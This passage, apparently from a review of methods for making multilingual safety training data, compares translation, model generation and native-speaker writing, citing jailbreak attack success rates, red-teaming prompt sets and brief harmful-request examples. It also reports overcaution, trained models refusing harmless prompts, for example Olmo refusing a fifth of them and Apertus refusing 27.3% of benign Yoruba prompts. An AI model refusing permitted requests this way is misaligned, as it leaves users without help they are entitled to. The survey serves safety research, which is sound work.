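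XSafety contains 25,200 translated queries. If the percentages refer to these, the proofreaders made about 3,900 changes in the first round and 860 in the second, but had to read about 50,000 queries over the two rounds. Most of the labour in post-editing is therefore reading, which a better translation system won't remove. The second round was still useful, since it changed about one query in 30. A developer making training data would also have to proofread the answers, which XSafety doesn't include because it is a test set.

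A language model can correct many translation errors before a person sees the text. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, built from native, translated and transcreated material. For the transcreated part, Google Translate or a language model drafts a translation of an English prompt. A language model then lists the draft's errors, grades them as critical, major or minor, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the draft still tests for the same harm. If the result falls below a threshold, the model rewrites the draft using the list of errors. Human reviewers check the output, including drafts that passed without a rewrite.

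Ning and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of 500 prompts in Bengali and Malay. Plain translation by a language model left errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full procedure, human inspectors found errors in 12% and 3%. The researchers say the procedure makes human refinement more efficient, but they report error rates and not editing time. Because reviewers still read every prompt, review time probably falls less than the error rate.

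Bengali's 71% is much higher than the 15.5% that XSafety's proofreaders changed, even though XSafety also includes Bengali. The two figures come from different translation systems, and XSafety's is an average over all its languages. The definition of an error probably matters too. LinguaSafe's checklist covers date formats, currencies, names and awkward style, so a prompt can count as faulty even if its meaning and label are correct. A developer who cares only about labels would have fewer corrections to make than LinguaSafe's figures suggest.

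LinguaSafe's reviewer instructions show one way to limit the use of expert time. A native or near-native speaker reviews each entry and records a confidence score from 0 to 5. A second person reviews at least 10% of entries. Safety experts and cultural consultants review a random 5%, plus every entry with a score of 3 or lower. The instructions also allow a translation to be more harmful than the original, but not less. That rule suits a test of whether models refuse, but it would be dangerous for a training set's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because their labels would be wrong if translation made them harmful.

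### Checking by machines

CultureGuard uses no human reviewers. Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA used it to produce 386,661 samples in English and eight other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The data train a separate classifier to label text as safe or unsafe, rather than training a model to refuse, so CultureGuard is evidence about how to translate safety data but not about the resulting safety gain.

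Its procedure starts with a model separating the culture-specific quarter of the English data from the rest. Mixtral-8x22B, a language model that does not refuse such work, then adapts that quarter to each target culture. For India, a request for a fake Social Security card to get a job becomes a request for a fake Aadhaar card to get a SIM card. Mixtral writes the adaptations in English because open models handle English better than the target languages. Four models then vote on whether each adapted text is safe, and the researchers keep the text only if the majority agrees with the original label. Finally, Google Translate translates both the adapted and the general examples, and two filters remove faulty translations.

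The first filter removes examples whose label changes in translation. It translates each text back into English and has a classifier label the result. In the researchers' illustration, "How do I pick a lock?" comes back from Hindi as "How do I open the lock?", and the label changes from unsafe to safe. The second filter has a language model score each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format. It removes only translations that score below 3.5 out of 5, because Joshi and colleagues consider a small change of meaning acceptable if the label does not change.

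That tolerance makes sense for a classifier, which needs only a text and a label. It would also do little harm to refusals, since "I can't help with that" fits many harmful prompts. It is riskier for harmless prompts with helpful answers. If a question about picking a lock is translated as one about opening it, detailed lock-picking instructions no longer answer the question, and the model learns to give irrelevant answers.

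Back-translation can also miss errors. The Spanish question about buying *maleza* could be translated back as "Where can I buy weed?", and the filter would pass it although a Spanish reader would think of gardening. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation can also introduce errors of its own, causing the filter to discard a sound translation. A native speaker of each language could estimate how often each problem occurs by reading a few hundred prompts.

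Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) ran a small check of this kind in *MrGuard*, which also trains a classifier rather than a model that refuses requests. To make the training data, they had GPT-4o-mini translate English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and then judge their safety again, and they discarded translations whose label had changed. They also asked it for localized variants with slang and local institutions, and for "challenging" variants that sound native and are hard to translate back.

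Volunteers, one native speaker per language, rated 100 sentences in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. A sentence scored 2 if the translation preserved both the label and the meaning, 1 if it preserved only the label, and 0 if it changed the label.

| Version of the prompt | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Localized variant | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
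| Challenging variant | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

The averages don't show which fault lowered them. The Chinese score of 1.75 could mean that a quarter of the translations kept their label but changed their meaning, or that one in eight changed its label. For the challenging Arabic variants, up to 34% of the labels could be wrong. With only one rater per language, small differences aren't meaningful, but the drop in Arabic from 1.98 to 1.32 is large. Making the Arabic prompts sound more native put their labels at greater risk, so a developer who asks a model for transcreation instead of plain translation should plan for more checking.

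### Does translated data make a model refuse more?

The most direct comparison comes from a five-week course project in early 2026, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*. Al Sahili fine-tuned the same model on English refusal data and on translations of it. The model was a multilingual version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The data came from STAR-1, about 1,000 English examples that teach a model to reason from a safety policy. GPT-4o mini translated them into Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. One run used translated prompts with English reasoning, and another translated both. A model judge scored the answers to two sets of harmful prompts in all five languages.

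| Training data | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

If every answer that isn't safe counts as a successful attack, English data improved safety by 28.6 points on StrongREJECT and 18.4 on JBB, while fully translated data improved it by 45.2 and 27.2. Translating the prompts accounts for most of the improvement over English-only training, although Al Sahili stresses the value of translating the reasoning. Translating the reasoning too added 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other, differences that could easily come from chance or the judge. This extra translation is poor value for money if the reasoning is the longest text in each example.

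The post doesn't give the number of examples in each run. If the multilingual runs used all five versions of STAR-1, they had five times as much data as the English-only run, the same confound as in RefusEU. The fully translated data often improved safety in English too, as one would expect from more training of any kind. Al Sahili suggests instead that the translations taught a more general safety procedure. Ruling out either explanation would require a run on equal amounts of data. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal.

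The larger comparison by Krasnodębska and colleagues can't settle the question, because its prompts were not translations. Wu and Brandao's disappointing results with added Italian data are a reason for caution.

Qin and colleagues found that training on translated prompts usually lowered the attack success rate, but not always. For comparison with their own method, they applied ordinary SFT and DPO to Qwen3-8B, using the same harmful queries in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, SFT lowered the rate from 12.7% to 3.8% in Arabic and from 22.2% to 8.9% in Bengali. On a second set, the Arabic rate fell from 13.4% to 9.2%, but the Bengali rate rose from 21.8% to 22.6%. DPO lowered both rates less than SFT did on MultiJail but more on the second set, where the Bengali rate fell to 15%.

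The training did little to improve safety in some languages outside the data. In Swahili, the attack success rate on MultiJail stayed near 95% with either method. In Javanese, it rose from 19.7% to 35.9% after SFT. These figures compare each trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show how much English data alone would have achieved. They do suggest that developers can't assume that translating safety data into a few languages will make a model safer in the others.

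Classifiers show a larger effect. In the CultureGuard experiments, a classifier trained on plain translations reached an F1 score of 81.69, averaged over nine languages and eight tests, while NVIDIA's earlier English-only classifier, built on the same base model, scored 64.22. (F1 is high only when a classifier catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.) The size of this gain may not carry over to models trained to refuse, which must not only recognise harm but also act on it and remain helpful.

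### Whose idea of harm

Translation gives every language the same prompts, so developers can see in which languages a model's refusals are weakest. It can also preserve expert judgments. If experts have already decided whether a borderline English prompt is harmful, a faithful translation can keep their label, and annotators don't have to debate the prompt again in each language.

Critics object to this reuse because the labels record what people in English-speaking countries regard as harmful. "Where can I buy pepper spray?" is an ordinary question in most of the United States, but Dutch law forbids civilians to own it. Even a perfect Dutch translation, paired with a helpful answer about shops, would teach the model to help with something illegal. Translated data also omits harms that have no English original to translate, such as the Filipino question about the Badjao. Neuwinger and colleagues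 add that translation usually keeps the English names, whereas native speakers who test a model change both the language and the names.

Researchers usually address the cultural limits of translation by adapting prompts to each culture. For example, CultureGuard changes a request for insults about Aboriginal Australians into one about the Ainu in Japan or the Roma in France, whereas a plain translation would keep the original group. But the process still starts with an English prompt and a fixed list of harm categories, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss harms specific to a culture. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the process left some prompts unchanged or edited them only superficially.

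The measured benefit of adaptation is small so far. Adaptation raised the classifier's average F1 from 81.69 to 82.78, and two of the eight tests account for most of the increase. Some of the tests, including XSafety, are largely translations themselves, so local knowledge does little to improve scores on them. On the prompts that native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues, the gain was also about one point, from 93.81 to 94.90, although the high starting score left little room for improvement.

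Tests of refusing models don't show a general weakness against localized prompts either. On Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test, seven of eight models gave unsafe answers less often when a local name replaced a generic one. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 2.6% of the localized prompts and 5.3% of the translated ones. The exception was Apertus 8B, with 12.2% for localized prompts and 10.1% for translated ones. The researchers also found individual failures that occurred only with the localized versions. The localized set is smaller because it includes only prompts into which a local name fits. Both this comparison and CultureGuard's began with English prompts, so neither measured how models respond to harms that an English dataset would never contain.

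## Generating safety data with multilingual models

Translation is limited to prompts that someone has already written in English. A multilingual model can also generate new prompts and answers, and can do so directly in the target language if it is proficient enough in that language. Generating examples then costs little, and most of the work is finding and removing the incorrect ones.

The developer first decides what the data should cover, using either a taxonomy (a list of harm categories) or seed prompts. A model then writes prompts for each category or variations of the seed prompts, and the same model or another one writes the answers. Model judges check the label, language and quality of each example, and the developer repairs or discards those that fail.

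Few projects rely on generation alone for their multilingual safety data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team made data for a separate safety classifier. The team divided its safety policy into narrow categories, collected seed prompts for each, and had language models write more, one keyword at a time. But it translated the results to cover 15 more languages.

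*Multi-SFT* (2026) reuses existing harmful prompts and generates only the answers. The prompts come from a multilingual version of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests whose original answers were unsafe. A Qwen3 model wrote safe replacements, and language experts reviewed them. Each prompt appears in only one of five languages, with 104 prompts per language. This avoids near-duplicate prompts, but a refusal taught in one language then has to transfer to the other four.

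### Self-Defence

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, proposed Self-Defence, an early automatic method in which a model produces the data for its own safety training. The developer supplies a few English examples. The model then writes more harmful requests in English, each with an explanation of why it is inappropriate, and more ordinary requests with helpful answers, also in English. Finally, it translates everything into the target languages. The instructions describe the task as making training data for a content filter, which is a legitimate reason to write harmful requests.

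The researchers tried this on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They produced 50 English training pairs, 15 with harmful requests and 35 with ordinary ones, and translated them into nine languages, for 500 pairs in all. They tested the model on MultiJail, a dataset they built by having native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into the same nine languages. Fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate in those languages from 10.19% to 3.95%. When an English jailbreak instruction accompanied each prompt, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60%.

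Only 150 of the 500 pairs concerned safety, so a small amount of data can change a model's behavior in other languages if it already refuses in English. The experiment didn't include a run on the English pairs alone, so it can't show how much the translations contributed.

Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety pairs and tested each model on a small sample of prompts.

| Share of safety pairs | Safe answers | Safe answers with the jailbreak instruction | Accuracy on two general tests |
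|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

Adding more safety data made the model safer but less accurate. The researchers suspect that the generated refusals lowered accuracy. Most of these refusals give only a brief reason for rejecting the request, and the researchers suggest fuller explanations. The smaller share of ordinary examples could also have lowered accuracy, since that share fell as safety data was added.

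### From prompts to templates

Neuwinger and colleagues used generation on a much larger scale to produce their corpus, MSafeTemp. The prompts come from their templates, in which labelled slots replace the harmful words. Google's Gemma 4 31B generates the text, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B evaluates it.

Suppose a prompt asks where to buy a certain medicine without a prescription. This invented example would become the template "Where can I buy ⟨controlled item⟩ without ⟨legal requirement⟩?" Gemma translates the words around the slots and leaves the slot names in English. It can then fill the slots in three ways:

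- A generic harmful fill names some other controlled product and the permit it requires.
- A benign fill produces an ordinary question, such as "Where can I buy concert tickets without a booking fee?"
- A local fill names a product and an authority that people in the target country would recognise.

A judge checks each template before and after translation. If it finds a fault in a translation, Gemma edits only the faulty words, in up to three rounds. Gemma also writes two paraphrases of every template and proposes five harmful fills for each version, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts per seed and language. It writes each prompt out in full, because inserting a term into the template would produce wrong case endings in Slavic languages or wrong noun prefixes in Zulu. A final judge checks that the prompt is harmful, fluent and coherent, and keeps the framing of the original.

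Local terms come from a "cultural card" that Gemma writes for each language, listing groups, organizations, events and institutions. In the training languages that have one, the card supplies 19 to 68 usable terms. A judge accepts a term only if it fits the slot, makes historical sense in the sentence, and doesn't swap victim and perpetrator. In one Swiss German case, an English prompt about refusing to hire women over 35 led to a generic version about older people and a local version about asylum seekers. The local version uses a phrase from a current Swiss debate and would not have come from translating the English prompt.

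The researchers expanded 2,500 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, into 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages. They reserved 500 of the original prompts, and everything derived from them, for testing and used the rest for training. For a separate test set, they expanded 200 prompts from HarmBench, an English benchmark of harmful requests, into about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages.

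### Where candidates are lost

The share of candidates that survive the checks, or yield, varies greatly between the steps.

| Step | Training corpus (WildGuardMix) | Test set (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid translated templates | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Harmful prompts obtained, of the maximum possible | 94% | 97% |
| Benign candidates accepted | 52% | 61% |
| Templates that admit a local term | 28% | 27% |
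| Prompts with local terms that pass the final judge | 91–95% | 91–95% |

The harmful branch loses little because it starts from prompts already known to be harmful. RefusEU had models write questions from scratch and kept only about 4% of them. A lenient judge can also produce a high pass rate, so the 99.5% isn't evidence of quality on its own.

Benign prompts are harder to make. In the HarmBench set, about three quarters of the rejected candidates were still unsafe. Some templates remain threatening whatever fills their slots. For example, a request to evade an inspection is suspicious even if the object is a bicycle. At a yield of 52%, Gemma had to write about 400,000 candidates to obtain the corpus's 207,000 benign prompts. A developer who budgets only for harmful prompts will therefore underestimate the cost of a balanced dataset.

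Most templates have no place for a local term because many harms have no local target. The 97,000 prompts that do contain local terms often repeat them. Across all languages, 2,317 distinct terms fill 122,000 slots, and in Swahili the five most common terms fill 77% of the slots.

### A million prompts from 2,500 seeds

The training part of MSafeTemp contains about 1.47 million prompts made from 2,000 seeds. Each seed has about 740 prompts, or 17 per language, which share a scenario and a structure. They also share a label, because Neuwinger and colleagues assign the harm category once, to the English seed. One wrong category therefore mislabels hundreds of prompts, and a local term can make a prompt more severe than the seed's label suggests. The researchers acknowledge this and leave relabelling a sample of the local prompts to future work.

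The seeds also limit what a model can learn from the corpus, because each new language adds rows but no new scenarios. WildGuardMix labels 2,490 of the 2,500 seeds as adversarial, meaning they wrap a harmful request in a story or a pretext, and more than a quarter of the resulting rows concern explicit content.

Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, gave unsafe answers to 10.1% of about 174,000 translated HarmBench prompts. If those prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.14 percentage points either way. But many of them descend from the same seeds, and when the researchers resampled whole seeds together with their descendants, the range was 8.4% to 11.9%. A test with about 1,100 independent prompts would be equally precise.

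Testing several variants of a template still reveals unsafe answers that a single one would miss. The larger Apertus 70B answered unsafely on the first fill for 12.3% of the HarmBench templates, and on at least one fill for 29.9%. Of the 3.7 million terms in the training corpus's harmful slots, 2.6 million are distinct, and this diversity doesn't differ significantly between high-resource and low-resource languages. But more paraphrases or fills per template brought diminishing returns, so a developer who wants broader coverage would do better to look for more seeds.

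### What human raters thought

Fifteen volunteers with experience in AI safety or content moderation each rated 40 prompts in a language they spoke natively or fluently. This produced 600 judgments in 11 languages.

| Label in the corpus | Rater agreed | Rater disagreed | Unsure or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Benign | 65.3% | 19.0% | 15.7% |

Neuwinger and colleagues explain that raters often saw harm in benign prompts that were fictional or only softened. Some disputes therefore come from different readings of the instructions, and others come from real errors.

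Few harmless prompts seem to be labelled harmful, but the more dangerous error, labelling a harmful prompt benign, may be common. If the 19% rate of this error found by the volunteer raters held for the whole corpus, about 39,000 of the benign prompts would be mislabelled. The damage depends on the answers, since a careful answer to a doubtful prompt can still be safe. A model judge verified the answers used for training, but the raters saw only prompts, so the study has no human evidence on whether the answers are safe.

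Sessions lasted at most about 30 minutes, so raters spent less than eight hours reading in total. The researchers prepared forms for 60 languages, but only 11 received ratings, none of them African or South Asian. Agreement with the labels also varied widely between languages. Raters agreed with 79 of 80 labels in German, but the single Greek rater agreed with 22 of 40 and scored the wording 3.4 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.4 overall. The researchers call the study interim and advise users to check labels with native speakers of the languages they care about.

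### Training results

The researchers first ran supervised fine-tuning on a mix of about 409,000 safety examples and 1.85 million general instructions. Roughly half of the safety examples had refusals and half had helpful answers. The researchers added short harmless requests because nearly all the short requests in the safety data would otherwise have been paired with refusals.

They then applied DPO to answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. A harmful prompt yielded a preference pair only if the model refused it in one attempt and answered it unsafely in another, which seldom happened after SFT. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs therefore came from benign prompts and taught the model to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. The second stage thus depends mainly on the kind of label that raters trusted less, although many of these pairs use simpler requests than those the raters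 saw.

The table gives results for three models that already had safety training. ASR and over-refusal are averages across the languages in the HarmBench set. OR-Bench is an English over-refusal test, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Stage | ASR | Over-refusal | Refusals on OR-Bench | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Released model | 10.3% | 10.3% | 82.6% | 63.3 |
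| | After SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 27.4% | 50.3 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 34.6% | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Released model | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% | 83.0 |
| | After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 75.6 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Released model | 15.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 84.0 |
| | After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 35.7% | 67.9 |
| | After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 68.5 |

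After both stages, the safety gains were 8.9 points for Apertus, 18.6 for Olmo and 13.9 for Llama. SFT produced nearly all of these gains, while DPO mainly reversed the rise in over-refusal. DPO reversed it fully for Apertus and almost fully for Llama, but Olmo still refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. Olmo's over-refusal in English stayed at about 10% throughout, so a test in English alone would not have shown the problem.

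Llama's results on OR-Bench look worse after training, with refusals up from 4.6% to 24.8%. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is well above zero. If so, the released Llama answered many prompts it should have refused. The overall rate doesn't show whether the trained model refuses the harmful ones.

Llama had less room to improve on tests from outside the project. After training on MSafeTemp, its rate of harmful answers fell from 0.8% to 0.5% on the prompts that native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues, and its average ASR outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9% on MultiJail. A version of Llama trained on RefusEU scored 0.0% on MultiJail, so a low ASR on that test did not require a dataset as large as MSafeTemp. On a multilingual test of toxic text, the Llama trained on MSafeTemp got worse, with its score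 rising from 4.4% to 6.1%.

#### Lower mathematics scores

Llama lost 15.5 points on GSM8K, Apertus 11.9 and Olmo 6.8. The researchers suggest that the general instruction data was poor or that SFT changed the models too aggressively. Their runs on base models, which have had no instruction training, give some support to the first explanation. The base version of Apertus 1.5, a newer model, scored 67.6 before SFT, 66.8 after SFT on the safety data alone, and 58.0 after SFT on the full mix. The base Llama went from 56.0 to 56.3 after SFT on the safety data alone. But the base model of the original Apertus lost about five points with or without the general instructions, so safety data alone can also lower math scores.

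A developer with better general instructions might therefore see a smaller drop. Fine-tuning each released model on the general instructions alone would show how much of the drop comes from the safety data.

#### Computing time

Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus for 3,543 steps on 128 Nvidia GH200 processors. They don't report the running time, but the computation can be roughly estimated. Each step processed up to 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the whole run processed at most about 1.9 billion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If each processor performs 400 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 60 processor-hours. The real figure may be several times higher, and DPO adds to it.

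Producing the data probably took more computation than this SFT run. If the final judge assessed every candidate separately, a 120-billion-parameter model ran about two million times, generating written reasoning each time. Earlier checks on templates, translations and paraphrases added to the computation. The researchers trained Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 rows from the full mix of 2.26 million, and Llama's ASR still fell to 1.7% after SFT. Far fewer generated prompts might therefore have been enough, but confirming this would require training the same model on different amounts of data.

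### Languages outside the training data

The HarmBench set includes 16 languages absent from the training corpus: Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Irish, Luxembourgish, Maltese, Nepali, Urdu, Welsh and Zulu. The table compares average ASR in these held-out languages with the average in the 43 training languages other than English.

| Model | Training languages, before | After SFT and DPO | Held-out languages, before | After SFT and DPO |
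|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The held-out languages end up almost as safe as the others. Many have close relatives in the corpus, such as Croatian for Bosnian or Spanish for Catalan, but that can't be the whole explanation. In Apertus, ASR fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian, which has none in the corpus. In the four-language experiment by Qin and colleagues, by contrast, ASR in Swahili stayed near 95%. They used a different model and different training data, so the number of languages is only one possible reason for the difference.

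The averages obscure poor results in some languages. Apertus's attack success rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Olmo's rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, even though the corpus included Amharic.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the data teaches a transferable habit of refusing. Their experiment supports this but does not show which part of the data is responsible. None of the training runs they compare used only the English portion, so English prompts alone might have produced much of the improvement in the other 59 languages.

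### Errors by the generator and the judge

Generation depends on two models, and each can fail in a way that the other doesn't catch.

The generator may refuse to write harmful text. Templates make translation easier, but Gemma still has to write the finished harmful prompts. The 94% yield suggests that it rarely refused. Generating preference pairs poses the same problem, and Neuwinger and colleagues did not use unsafe answers from a model with weaker safeguards to make more pairs.

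A generator is also likely to be weaker in small languages, and the benign prompts show signs of this. In the 44-language corpus, the harmful prompts contain about 81,000 filled slots in Yoruba and 88,000 in English, but the benign prompts contain about 5,500 in Yoruba and 12,000 in English, so a model trained on this data gets fewer examples of when to help in Yoruba. After training, Apertus's rate of unsafe answers to harmful Yoruba prompts fell from 26.7% to 1.2%, but its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 0% to 27.3%. Part of the safety gain in Yoruba may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. The shortage of benign examples can't be the only cause of this over-refusal, because Amharic has even fewer and its over-refusal rate rose only to 4.3%.

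Judges also make errors. In early versions of the pipeline, the judge sometimes reasoned that a prompt was harmful and then returned the opposite verdict, which caused most of the rejections at that stage. The researchers now ask for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combine the answers in code. They also removed a grammar check after an audit in German found that most of its objections were false and that some of its corrections introduced new mistakes. They found these problems because they could read German, and they might not have noticed an equally bad check in Amharic.

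To keep a model from approving its own mistakes, the researchers chose a generator and judges from different model families. But models from one family, GPT-OSS, filtered the prompts, verified the training answers, labelled the preference pairs and scored the trained models. If that family misjudges a type of request, the training data will contain the error, and trained models that repeat it will score higher.

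To address this concern, Neuwinger and colleagues had two judges from Meta's Llama family check 5,000 answers. On harmless prompts, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the original judge about refusals in 95% of cases. On harmful prompts, it agreed in 74% of cases and confirmed fewer than half of the answers that the original judge had rated unsafe. The researchers attribute this to the original judge being stricter, since it also counts partial compliance as unsafe. Training lowered ASR under every judge, but the estimated drop varied, ranging from 10.7 to 17 points for Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench.

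Models can all make the same mistake, most likely in languages they all know poorly, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct. Human labels provide a more independent test. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an F1 score above 0.9 for the combined labels of several models, measured against human annotations. That score applies only to the languages in the annotated set, so a developer who wants the same assurance in Yoruba needs people who can label Yoruba prompts.

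## Having native speakers write and label the data

Native speakers can write safety examples and check those a model produces. They know which insults, laws and disputes matter where they live, and how people there would phrase a dangerous request. Three projects, one in Indonesian, one in Japanese and one in six languages, trained models on data written at least partly by native speakers, and each reported far fewer unsafe answers afterwards. None compared its model with one trained on the same amount of translated data, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the native speakers.

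### From recruitment to a finished example

The developer needs people who speak the language natively, can write it, and read English well enough to follow the guidelines. Some topics also require a doctor or a lawyer. Each requirement leaves fewer candidates, even for languages with tens of millions of speakers. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a test set in ten African languages. They had one volunteer per language to check the Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa translations, and none for the other six languages, because expert native speakers were scarce.

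Working with local institutions can widen the pool of contributors. The prompts behind UbuntuGuard came from a Google pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, which Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amplify Initiative*. Several of the researchers worked at universities in Uganda and Kenya. The pilot used an Android app to collect 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages from 155 experts, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, who wrote about 52 queries each.

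The writers then need guidelines that define harm clearly enough for different people to apply them in the same way. Aakanksha and colleagues gave their writers nine categories of harm and a survey to calibrate their judgement before they started. The writers also had to label each prompt as a global or local harm. Under the guidelines, a question about the best way to consume marijuana counts as local because many countries allow it. A mother's question about her "little monkey" also counts as local, because the phrase is an endearment in some languages but very offensive in Persian. Many submissions still had this label wrong, according to the guidelines.

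Besides writing each prompt, native speakers used the form to record its dialect, alphabet and harm categories. They also wrote up to two English translations without Google Translate, one for the sense and one more literal. The translations let developers review prompts in a language they can't read, but make each example take longer to produce.

Answers take longer still to write when the right answer is more than a refusal. For *AnswerCarefully*, Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) had people write both the questions and the answers for 1,800 Japanese pairs. One question is a request to spread news online that the Japanese prime minister has died. In the reference answer, the writer explains that the government would announce a real death and that spreading a false report could lead to prosecution, which required some knowledge of Japanese institutions and law. On contested subjects,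 the answers present several viewpoints without taking a side.

People also disagree about labels, so a project needs a rule for settling disputes. When Suzuki and colleagues tested 12 models on 183 questions, three people scored every answer from 1 (a major safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). The person who had written the guidelines decided the final score if the scores differed by two points or more or fell on both sides of the line between safe and unsafe. The scoring took nearly 6,600 ratings, not counting these final decisions.

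The work can be distressing. The categories that Aakanksha and colleagues used include self-harm, sexual exploitation and incitement to violence, and their writers had to invent hundreds of such requests per language. A developer can warn people beforehand, let them decline categories, keep sessions short and offer counselling. Writers may also face legal risks in countries such as Indonesia, where insulting a religion can be a crime. Published papers give little guidance on these problems. The ethics statement in *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers misuse of the dataset but not how making it affected the people involved.

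### Pay, hours and agreement

The published figures are too sparse to support a price per example.

| Project | Human work | Pay | Hours | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | 7,419 prompts in eight languages, plus ratings of model answers | "Compensated", no rate given | Not given | People and GPT-4 gave the same label to 67–82% of answers |
| Azmi and colleagues | 321 handwritten Indonesian prompts, plus checking and editing | Not given | Not given | High between people and GPT-4o, no coefficient given |
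| Suzuki and colleagues | 1,800 Japanese pairs, plus ratings of model answers | Contracted annotators | – | Correlation of 0.67–0.70 between pairs of people |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | 80 translated items checked, 20 in each of four languages | Volunteers | Not given | Not measured, one checker per language |

A correlation of 0.67 to 0.70 between two people's scores leaves room for many disagreements, since 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together exactly. It was measured in only one language and on a detailed scale. GPT-4's correlation with the average human score was 0.51 with only the question and the model's answer, and 0.67 with the reference answer as well. So the reference answers that people wrote for training also made GPT-4 a more reliable judge.

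Labelling is much faster than writing. The volunteers who rated Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts needed at most about 45 seconds for each. If we assume that writing, translating and labelling a prompt takes ten minutes, 900 prompts would take one person 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Calendar time can be longer. Suzuki and colleagues released their first 945 pairs in April 2024 and the remaining 855 in September. The first batch came from both project members and contracted annotators, according to *LLM-jp* (2024), a report on the Japanese project behind the dataset.

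### The Aya red-teaming prompts

Aakanksha and colleagues' Aya red-teaming dataset dates from 2024. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Aya is a family of multilingual models from the company Cohere. Its writers produced between 782 and 1,009 prompts per language.

| Language | Prompts | Global harms | Local harms | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 987 | 569 | 418 | 42% |
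| French | 813 | 450 | 363 | 45% |
| Spanish | 782 | 510 | 272 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 608 | 307 | 34% |
| Arabic | 900 | 730 | 170 | 19% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 747 | 260 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 764 | 242 | 24% |
| Filipino | 1,009 | 512 | 497 | 49% |

The researchers took 100 seed prompts from each language for training, half global and half local. If the seeds came only from the six languages used in the experiment (all but Serbian and Filipino), the researchers turned 600 human-written prompts into 5,457 training examples, about nine per seed.

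The researchers then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in several ways, mixing in 30,000 general-purpose examples. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, for the English prompts and their machine translations into the other five languages. It also shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary requests, and a score for translation into English, where higher is better.

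| Training | Harmful answers | Preferred on ordinary requests | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – | 37.8 |
| SFT on a randomly chosen answer from each pair | 21.0% | 58.8% | 31.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answer | 13.6% | 67.4% | 32.5 |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% | 33.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% | 29.5 |

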